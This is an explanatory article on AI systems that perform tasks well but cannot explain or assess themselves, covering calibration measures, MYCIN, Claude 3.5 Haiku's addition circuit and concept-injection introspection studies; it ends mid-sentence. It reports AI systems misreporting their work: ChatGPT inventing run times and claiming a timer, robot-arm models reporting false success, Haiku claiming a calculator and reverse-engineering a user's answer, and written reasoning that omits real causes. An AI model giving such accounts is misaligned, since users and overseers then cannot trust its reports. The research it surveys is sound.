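# AI systems that perform tasks well but cannot explain or assess themselves

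## What it means for a system to do a task well and know itself badly

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a task very well and still be unable to explain how it does it, estimate how likely it is to succeed, or recognise that it has just failed. Task competence here means how well a system performs a task, judged by results alone. Self-knowledge means any accurate information about itself that a system can report or act on, whether or not the system is conscious.

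In the spring of 2026, for example, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation, but its voice mode had no timer. A TikTok user asked it to time a one-mile run and announced about five seconds later that the run was over. According to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026), ChatGPT gave a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then confirmed in an interview that the voice model could not start a timer, and the user played that statement to the chatbot. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, it answered "I definitely have a time capability" and gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for another imaginary mile. These exchanges predate the new ChatGPT voice models that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced in July.

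### Three kinds of self-knowledge

ChatGPT's answers about the run were wrong in three ways. They misdescribed how the system works, since it had no clock. They overestimated how well it would do, since it could not perform the job it had accepted. And they misreported what it had just done, since it had measured nothing.

Self-knowledge of how a system works covers which parts of the input mattered and what steps led from them to the answer. Self-knowledge of how well it will do is a forecast, which can be as simple as a percentage. Self-knowledge of what it has just done is a report of its recent actions and their results, such as whether a cup it put on a shelf is still there or a later step knocked it off.

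Psychologists study similar abilities in people under the name metacognition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a loop in which a person assesses their own competence and uses that to decide what to do next. (LLMs are large language models, the programs trained on text that underlie chatbots.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities for judging AI systems, includes knowledge of one's own abilities, limitations and habits, and remarks that one could treat this knowledge as a special case of knowledge about the world. This view usefully makes self-knowledge less mysterious, since a chatbot could learn from the manual that it has no timer, just as a customer would.

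AI researchers now use the psychological term loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that they apply it to anything from confidence scores to a model's written reflections on its own output. It also explains why the underlying abilities matter for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent has to know what it does not know, when to verify something, how much effort a job will take and when the job is finished.

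A system can have one kind of self-knowledge and lack the others. A program that stores its past results can forecast its success rate at a familiar task without containing any description of how it works. A language model can add two numbers correctly and then describe a method it did not use. A system may also have the right information and still give the wrong report. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms controlled by general AI models, found that the models often detected that something looked wrong, explained it away and reported success.

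### Why competence does not bring self-knowledge

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure repeatedly gives the network a task, scores the output, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the tasks, the scoring and the adjustment procedure, but not the method the network ends up using.

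Suppose two networks give identical answers to every training question, one by calculating and the other by matching each question to similar ones. They receive the same score whether or not either could accurately describe its method, so training does not directly reward that ability. Many narrow systems could not describe their methods anyway, because they output only board moves or motor commands.

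A language model can explain its answer when a user asks, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that this process has no access to information about how the model reached the answer. It also notes that asking for an explanation may change the answer, in which case the model explains a different decision from the one it would have made without the request.

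The timer episode fits this account. Ordinary training probably explains the behaviour without any instruction to lie, though Business Report described ChatGPT as "programmed to lie". People who agree to time a run usually report a time at the end, and a model trained on human conversation will tend to do the same.

The argument shows that training does not aim at self-knowledge, but not that self-knowledge cannot arise. A network might acquire some as a by-product if it helped with something that training does reward. This is more likely for forecasts and completion checks than for accounts of inner workings, because an agent that stops too early fails its task and loses the reward. Developers can also train these two abilities directly by running the task and scoring the forecast or the report against what happened. They cannot do the same for accounts of a large network's method, because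 nobody has a true account to score them against.

### MYCIN, a program that could answer "why"

Some earlier AI programs did not have this problem. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules that its builders had learned from human experts. Under Rule 37, for instance, if an unidentified organism had certain laboratory features and the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

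*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN used such rules to answer a physician's questions. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (finding the category of the organism), the conditions of Rule 37 already established, the condition still open, and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY moved up a level and showed why the category mattered. HOW worked in the other direction, showing the grounds for a fact already on record. The answer was sometimes another rule and sometimes "You said so", with the number of the question.

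MYCIN could do all this without reflecting on itself. During each consultation it built a record, called the history tree, of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal and whether each had succeeded. The explanation routines looked up the relevant entry and translated the rule into English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the facility began as a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the current rule in programming code. The group then realised that an English version would be useful to doctors.

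MYCIN also performed its task well. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program and to human prescribers, including five Stanford faculty specialists. Eight outside experts, who didn't know that one set of prescriptions came from a computer, rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledged, but the result at least shows that a program could explain itself and still perform as well as the experts.

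The limits of MYCIN's explanations became apparent when William Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students. One rule told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but Clancey pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that this reason appeared nowhere in the program, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. He added that physicians, too, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. The weights in MYCIN's rules about causes also mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it, so nobody could read 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. MYCIN therefore had a good record of how it reached its advice but a much poorer basis for estimating whether the advice was correct.

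A neural network has no equivalent of Rule 37 to look up. One could print all its numbers and every multiplication it performed, but a physician would learn nothing from this complete record of the computation.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output. They may learn this from the system itself, as MYCIN's users did, or from outside tools. The simplest outside tool is a counterfactual test, which changes one part of the input and runs the system again to see whether the output changes. Other tools look inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2014 produced pictures of what the layers of an image-recognition network respond to, and found that early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Another method, the probing classifier, trains a small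 second model to read a property, such as the length of a sentence, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

Outside tools give people knowledge about a system but don't improve the system's knowledge of itself. These tools also lag well behind the systems they are used to study. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

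A plausible explanation sounds right to a human reader, but it is faithful only if it names what caused the output. In 2017 researchers found that an image-recognition system had learned to identify horse pictures by a copyright tag that appeared on them. Explaining its answers by the horse's mane and four legs would have been plausible but not faithful, because the system relied on the tag.

The same difference appears in the step-by-step reasoning that many language models now write before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that this text often reads like a logical derivation yet omits factors that influenced the answer. Researchers have also trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately. A reader therefore cannot tell from the fluency of written reasoning whether the answer depended on it, though the reasoning may still be useful.

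Testing whether an explanation is faithful is difficult because there is usually no true account to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, that each proxy depends on its own assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests do not suit the explanations models give of themselves. Counterfactual tests can still reveal some omissions. If removing the copyright tag changes the answer, the tag mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out is at best incomplete.

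### Measuring forecasts and reports

Forecasts and completion reports are easier to check because they can be compared with the outcome of the task. Three measures recur in the research, and a small example shows how they work. A system states 90% confidence before each of ten tasks and succeeds at six.

The calibration gap is the mean stated confidence minus the success rate. Here it is 90% minus 60%, or 30 percentage points of overconfidence. A negative figure would mean underconfidence.

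AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, a system's ability to give higher confidence to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The system's six successes and four failures make 24 success-failure pairs. It stated 90% confidence every time, so all 24 pairs are ties and its AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5, the same as guessing.

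Balanced accuracy applies to yes-or-no judgements, such as "I will succeed" or "the task is done". It is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. If a robot completes six of ten tasks but reports "done" after all ten, 60% of its reports are true. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, no better than chance, because it identified all of the successes and none of the failures.

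The measures can give very different results. In the table below, the system succeeds at the same six tasks each time, and only its stated confidence changes. For balanced accuracy, any confidence above 50% counts as a prediction of success.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 30 points | 0.50 | 50% |
| 60% on every task | 0 points | 0.50 | 50% |
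| 99% on the six successes, 95% on the four failures | 37.4 points | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% on five successes and one failure, 40% on the other four tasks | 10 points | 0.79 | 79% |

If a system succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always states 60% confidence, it has no calibration gap, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to give it. A system that states 99% for every task it will get right and 95% for every task it will fail is badly overconfident, but a supervisor who knew this pattern could set a threshold of 97% and catch every failure in advance.

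Even a good score on self-assessment does not prove self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that a model can become more reliable in practice by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult. This requires no information about what the model knows, since anyone else who saw the questions could do the same.

### General systems, one task at a time

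Many of the systems that show this gap are no longer limited to one task, as MYCIN was to treating infections. Xie and colleagues tested general models on robot arms, which the models controlled through software that programmers otherwise use to write code. It may seem odd to keep examining such models one task at a time.

Self-knowledge is best judged one task at a time, partly because a system's forecast or report is right or wrong only relative to some definition of success, which a particular task supplies. Self-knowledge on one task is also weak evidence of self-knowledge on another. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) studied models that take in both images and text. When models trained to predict their own accuracy were tested on kinds of visual task left out of that training, they still could not identify which kinds were hard for them.

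An outsider who knew only other models' average scores could do much better. They could tell which of two kinds of task is harder for a given model in 94 to 98% of pairs, because tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them. The outsider would necessarily be wrong wherever a model's strengths differ from the common pattern. Self-knowledge would be most useful in those cases, but training a model on its own results did not reliably provide it.

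## A language model that adds correctly and misdescribes how

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answers 95. When a user asks how it got there, it describes the method children learn at school, but researchers who traced the calculation inside the network found a different one. The sum is one of several case studies in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the tracing tools and describes the addition in more detail.

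### Features and attribution graphs

A language model turns text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing many artificial neurons. Looking at which neurons are active usually does not show what the model is doing, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using a much larger set of units, 30 million in the case of Haiku. Only a small number of these units are active at once. The researchers call them features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

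An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another while the model produced one token. Each point is a feature, and each line shows how strongly one feature raised or lowered another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the researchers discard the weak ones and group similar features by hand. The graph describes the imitation of the model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, the researchers change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

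Addition suits this method well because the researchers could check exactly what each feature responds to. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that depends on the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on the last digit of each number appears as a regular grid.

### Two paths to 95

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path through the graph computes an approximate sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92.

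A parallel path deals only with final digits. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle one a "lookup table" feature because it does the job of the one-digit addition table that many people have memorized.

Neither path is enough by itself. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 45 or 85. But 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92, and it gets support from both paths. (The two paths are a simplification. Ameisen and colleagues count three, because they divide the estimate into a low-precision and a medium-precision path.)

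In the school method, 6 plus 9 makes 15, and the 1 carries to the tens column, where 1 plus 3 plus 5 makes 9. The traced circuit has no carrying step and doesn't need one, because the estimate already places the total in the nineties.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of particular features in Haiku, and found that they could disturb either path without much affecting the other. For example, reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the final-digit path, left the estimate mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The separation of the paths is a firmer result than the particular wrong digits, which the researchers warn against reading much into. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8 in 98, but reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, whereas adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92.

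Replacing one lookup feature with another gave a cleaner result, though on a different prompt. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in many texts that contain no plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. Another text was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next thing to write was the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the feature adds final digits and that Haiku had not memorised the answer to 36 plus 59.

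### The model's own account

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and then asked it to explain briefly how it had got that answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made it switch to the school method.

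Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying, but it learned to add as training automatically adjusted its internal numbers to favour whatever gave the right digits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that the training text offers no hints about how a network should add within its own layers. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, similarly told Scientific American that Claude draws on "sci-fi archetypes" when it describes its own experience.

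The explanation is plausible, but the addition study did not test it. One test would be to train a model on many texts in which people add by estimating the total and looking up the last digit. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the model's account of its method should change even if its method does not.

### The claimed calculator

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku harder problems to solve in writing, including one that required the cosine of 23,423. Haiku can't compute this directly, but it stated a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers think the model was guessing. They add that the graph could have missed something, such as a general bias towards values near 1 and −1, where the cosines of random numbers tend to fall.

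In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value, with the number in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, Haiku changed its written working to reach the new one.

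For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64 to reach its answer, which matched its written working. It got 8 for that step whatever answer the user suggested, although it sometimes wavered first.

Anyone who knows the product knows it had no calculator, so the calculator claim is easy to refute. The claim about carrying is harder to catch because Haiku could have added that way.

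### How far the addition case can be trusted

The tools capture only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample of the successes. The graphs also omit the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The model could therefore perform a carrying step that the tools don't detect.

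The digits in the model's answers could not show whether it was estimating or carrying, because either a low estimate or a forgotten carry would turn 95 into 85. This is a problem for *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which infers hidden carries partly from digits that are wrong by exactly one. That inference assumes the model adds the digits in each column correctly and can only get the carry wrong.

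Other researchers have looked for carries inside other models, with mixed results. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested for a distinct "carry the one" variable in a Llama model by transferring internal activity from one sum to another. The test appeared to find the variable in pairs of sums where the carry and the tens digit always changed together, but it failed completely with random pairs, where they did not.

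Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a more direct test on Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Small probes could detect the carry in the network's activity. Dalton then tried to change the carry to see whether the answer would change to match. With one method, the fully trained model gave the matching answer in 12.5% of 64 sums, and with another it never did. The probes may have been detecting something correlated with the carry rather than the carry itself. If a network represents the total as 95 rather than 85, a probe can use that information to detect that a carry was due.

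There is strong evidence that Haiku's account left out the estimate, which is a large part of how it gets the sum, but weaker evidence that it did nothing like carrying.

A person who asks "how did you get that?" about a sum often wants a way to check it, and column addition is the standard way. A teacher who knows by heart that 12 times 12 is 144 may well answer the same question by multiplying it out. For that reason, I would accept the reply as a fair answer if it had said "you can add the ones and carry the 1". But it used the past tense, and a user who took it as a record of what the model did would be misinformed. Lindsey and colleagues report a single exchange with a short, everyday question, and the result might have been different if they had asked specifically about the network's internal computation.

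A wrong account also doesn't prove that the model had no access to the right one. Eftekharizadeh (2026) makes this point in *What Would Falsify It?* about explanations that omit a known cause. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the expert's view as the reason. The part of the computation that writes the explanation might never use the information about the expert, or it might use it without mentioning it, and the text would be the same either way. Eftekharizadeh intervened inside the models to find out which was happening, but the results were mostly inconclusive. Either possibility could also explain why Haiku didn't mention its estimate.

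### Other models and written working

Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 36 plus 59 study on a newer Claude model, examining both the circuit and the self-report, though there is related work on other arithmetic.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit multiplication in three small open models. The models had to write out two partial products and add them. For 47 times 36, these are 282 and 1,410, which sum to 1,692. To see whether the written steps mattered, the researchers altered one of them. If 282 is changed to 287 and the model then writes 1,697, it is using its written working. If it still writes 1,692, it got the answer another way. The researchers used the results to train a probe that distinguishes these cases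 from the model's internal activity.

By this measure, Qwen3-8B wrote coherent steps that did not produce its answer in 23.6% of cases, and Gemma-2-9B did so in 15.8%. Llama-3.1-8B more often failed in the opposite way, by relying on its partial products but writing down the wrong total. These rates are rough, since the probes were right in 83 to 91% of held-out cases across the study's tasks. Still, the mismatch appears fairly common and not limited to Haiku. Hong and colleagues also reduced it through training, but in multiplication they did so mainly by making the models calculate the way they had written.

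Written steps are often part of the calculation, though. Dalton had Olmo-3 write out its additions before answering, then blocked the model from looking back at selected statements. After the last stage of training, statements about carries affected what followed more than randomly chosen statements did. Two earlier versions of the model also answered more accurately when given the final version's working than when given working from either earlier version. "Carried the 1" can therefore be a largely true account when a model writes it before answering. Haiku had to answer in one word, so it could not write down a carry first.

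Newer Claude models seem able to report some silent arithmetic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a tool that lists the words a model's internal activity would make it more likely to say later. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The tool showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the copied text. Replacing the internal pattern for one word with the pattern for another often changed what the model reported. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

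These reportable patterns make up no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and much of what it does well happens outside them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes replacing the "Spanish" pattern with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but when told to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. I suspect that adding two small numbers is also automatic in this way, and that a calculation with named intermediate steps, such as 3² − 2, is not.

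### The comparison with people

Psychologists use the word confabulation for a sincere account of one's own reasons that is made up after the fact. The classic work is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation use a common theory of why someone would choose a stocking, rather than observing the cause of their own choice. That is why outsiders who hear about the situation tend to give the same reasons.

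Haiku's reply fits this description closely. Almost anyone would explain how to add 36 and 59 the same way, and nothing in the reply required access to the model's own computation.

However, people can usually describe how they do mental arithmetic. Someone who added 60 to 36 and took away 1 can say so. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step computations. They compare the addition result to choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made after an experimenter has secretly switched the options. On this view, Haiku's fast, parallel addition is best compared to recognising a face, which people also do well and explain badly. Children also mostly learn to carry and to talk about carrying in the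 same lessons, while Haiku acquired the two abilities separately.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, observe that in people the ability to explain something usually goes with the ability to do it, so a poor explanation is a fair reason to doubt someone's understanding. They argue that this inference is risky for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. It is just as risky to infer a model's ability from a correct explanation. A pupil who explains carrying correctly can probably add ten-digit numbers, because the procedure is the same for every column. Haiku explained carrying just as correctly, but that is no evidence that it could add ten-digit numbers in one step, since the circuit behind its answer relied on an estimate and a table of final digits.

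Self-explanations can still help predict a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one decision helped an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. For the best model, the explanations corrected about a third of the observer's wrong predictions. The observer does not need to know about the circuit that produced the decision, as long as the explanation names the considerations that affect the model's decisions in those cases.

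## Whether language models can report their own workings

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition was plausible, but introspection requires a self-report that is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes. Researchers mainly test for this by changing something inside a model and checking whether its report changes to match, or by comparing the model's account of itself with that of an outsider who has the same evidence. A model that does better than the outsider has privileged access to itself. Both kinds of experiment have given positive results, but critics dispute what they mean.

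### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words. The result is a vector, or list of numbers. Adding it to the model's activity at some layer makes the concept active even though the word appears nowhere in the text. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

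Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy means that the model's description of its state is true. Grounding means that the description depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded. Internality means that the state influences the description inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own three sentences about the sea that something is pushing it towards the sea does not meet this criterion, because any reader could infer the same from the text.

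The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask a model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey requires the model to register that it has the thought before or while it reports it. The experiments offer only indirect evidence of this. Stimulating the concept of dust makes the word "dust" more likely but does not in itself make "yes, I detect something" more likely, so a model that says yes has presumably done more than voice the stimulated concept.

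Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the most effective strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and write coherently. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The success rate is low, but a model that was guessing would have raised false alarms and hardly ever named the right concept.

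The model failed in different ways. After "ocean" was injected, it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections tended to overwhelm the model. When the word was "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Even successful replies often included details that nobody could check, such as how intense the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up.

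Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also considered that the model might claim to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the concept. Even when invited to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Telling the model what to look for mattered much more. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

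Another experiment was closer to what a model might need to do in ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The visible text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread".

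### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

Concept injection avoids a flaw that has undermined other experiments. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a study in which Llama models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted one set of these labels as well as the models did, so predicting them did not require access to anything internal. With concept injection, the input words are the same whether or not the researcher intervenes, so they can't reveal the intervention.

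Singh and colleagues object to Lindsey's conclusion for a different reason. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activity" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. So they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up. This produces an unusual state without any injection.

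Because outsiders cannot alter Claude's activity, the researchers used open models. Several reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", but they also mistook many gaslight trials for injections. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reported an injection in 36% of injected trials, 33% of gaslight trials and 20% of trials with neither. The models did no better when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the instructions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40% of injected trials as injections and 38% as prompt manipulations.

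This shows that a model can succeed at Lindsey's task without recognising an injection as such. It is weaker evidence about what Opus 4.1 did, because the 70B Llama model detected injections best at layer 2 of about 80, whereas Opus 4.1 detected them best two-thirds of the way through. Nearly the whole network processes a vector added at layer 2, much as it processes the words of the prompt, so it is not very surprising that Llama confused the vector with those words.

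Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder task with this objection in mind. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not use text it had already written. Three open models chose the right word in 44 to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size instead, the models scored below chance. However, the models sometimes reported an injection when there was none, and the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best.

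Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One group, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports an injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which word it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model mostly stopped reporting injections, even if the router heads still carried the location.

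Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection can be the same thing. In their view, detecting a change in one's own activity is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold would detect injections reliably, but would no more monitor itself than a thermostat does. They compare real self-monitoring to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them. They acknowledge that even a model that passed their three-answer test would not have shown this ability. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strictly to define introspection.

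Evidence from inside a network also needs careful controls. Eftekharizadeh, who studied explanations that left out an expert's influence, found a direction in one model's activity that encoded which option the expert had named. Editing it shifted what the model was likely to write next in its explanation. Most of this shift had nothing to do with the expert, so it did not prove that the explanation drew on the expert's view. Editing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same shift.

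### Training models to describe themselves

Lindsey's models had no special training for the task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn to describe itself, and whether it would learn to do so better than other models would learn to describe it. They first used standard outside tools to establish facts about a target model, then trained several "explainer" models to state those facts. One explainer was a copy of the target. The target stayed fixed during this training, so the copy learned to describe the model as it was before the training.

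The explainers learned three tasks. In feature description, the explainer received a vector from inside the target and had to describe the sort of text that activates it, such as names of cities. In activation patching, it had to predict what happens when researchers replace part of the target's activity. For example, the target might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy" if researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". In input ablation, the explainer received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to what.

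| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained model of another family | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a feature (similarity to a reference description, out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Predicting the effect of replacing internal activity (fully correct answers) | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint (fully correct answers) | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 58% | 9% |

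Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. This advantage also reduces the need for reference descriptions, which are expensive to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than the copy's.

Singh and colleagues reply that this advantage follows from the architecture. Each network has its own way of encoding information in numbers, so a copy of Llama can read a vector from Llama directly, but Qwen first has to learn a translation. They attribute the advantage to compatible formats and do not see it as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

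Li and colleagues' own results on feature description support this reply. Llama-3-8B, an earlier and separate model from the same family, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as the copy did, scoring 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64 at first, but 74 with a translation layer that the researchers had trained in advance. A model can therefore explain a different model well if the two encode information in a similar way.

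The argument about formats is weaker for the hint task, where the copy had its largest advantage, because both explainers read the same question and hint and neither received a vector from the target. To predict that Qwen would switch from B to C without the hint, an explainer mainly has to know how Qwen would answer the plain question. A copy of Qwen can probably find out by answering the question itself. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study of self-prediction by Felix Binder and colleagues. They accept that such self-simulation is privileged access, because an outsider cannot do it, but deny that it requires the model to represent its own states. Similarly, a person can find out whether a joke makes them laugh by hearing it, without learning why it does.

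### CHIVE and the misread function

Planted hints are convenient for experiments because the researchers know the cause in advance. In ordinary use, the causes of a model's mistakes are more varied and often surprising. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find such causes automatically. CHIVE runs a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in several ways, reruns the target on each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

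In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code containing this function:

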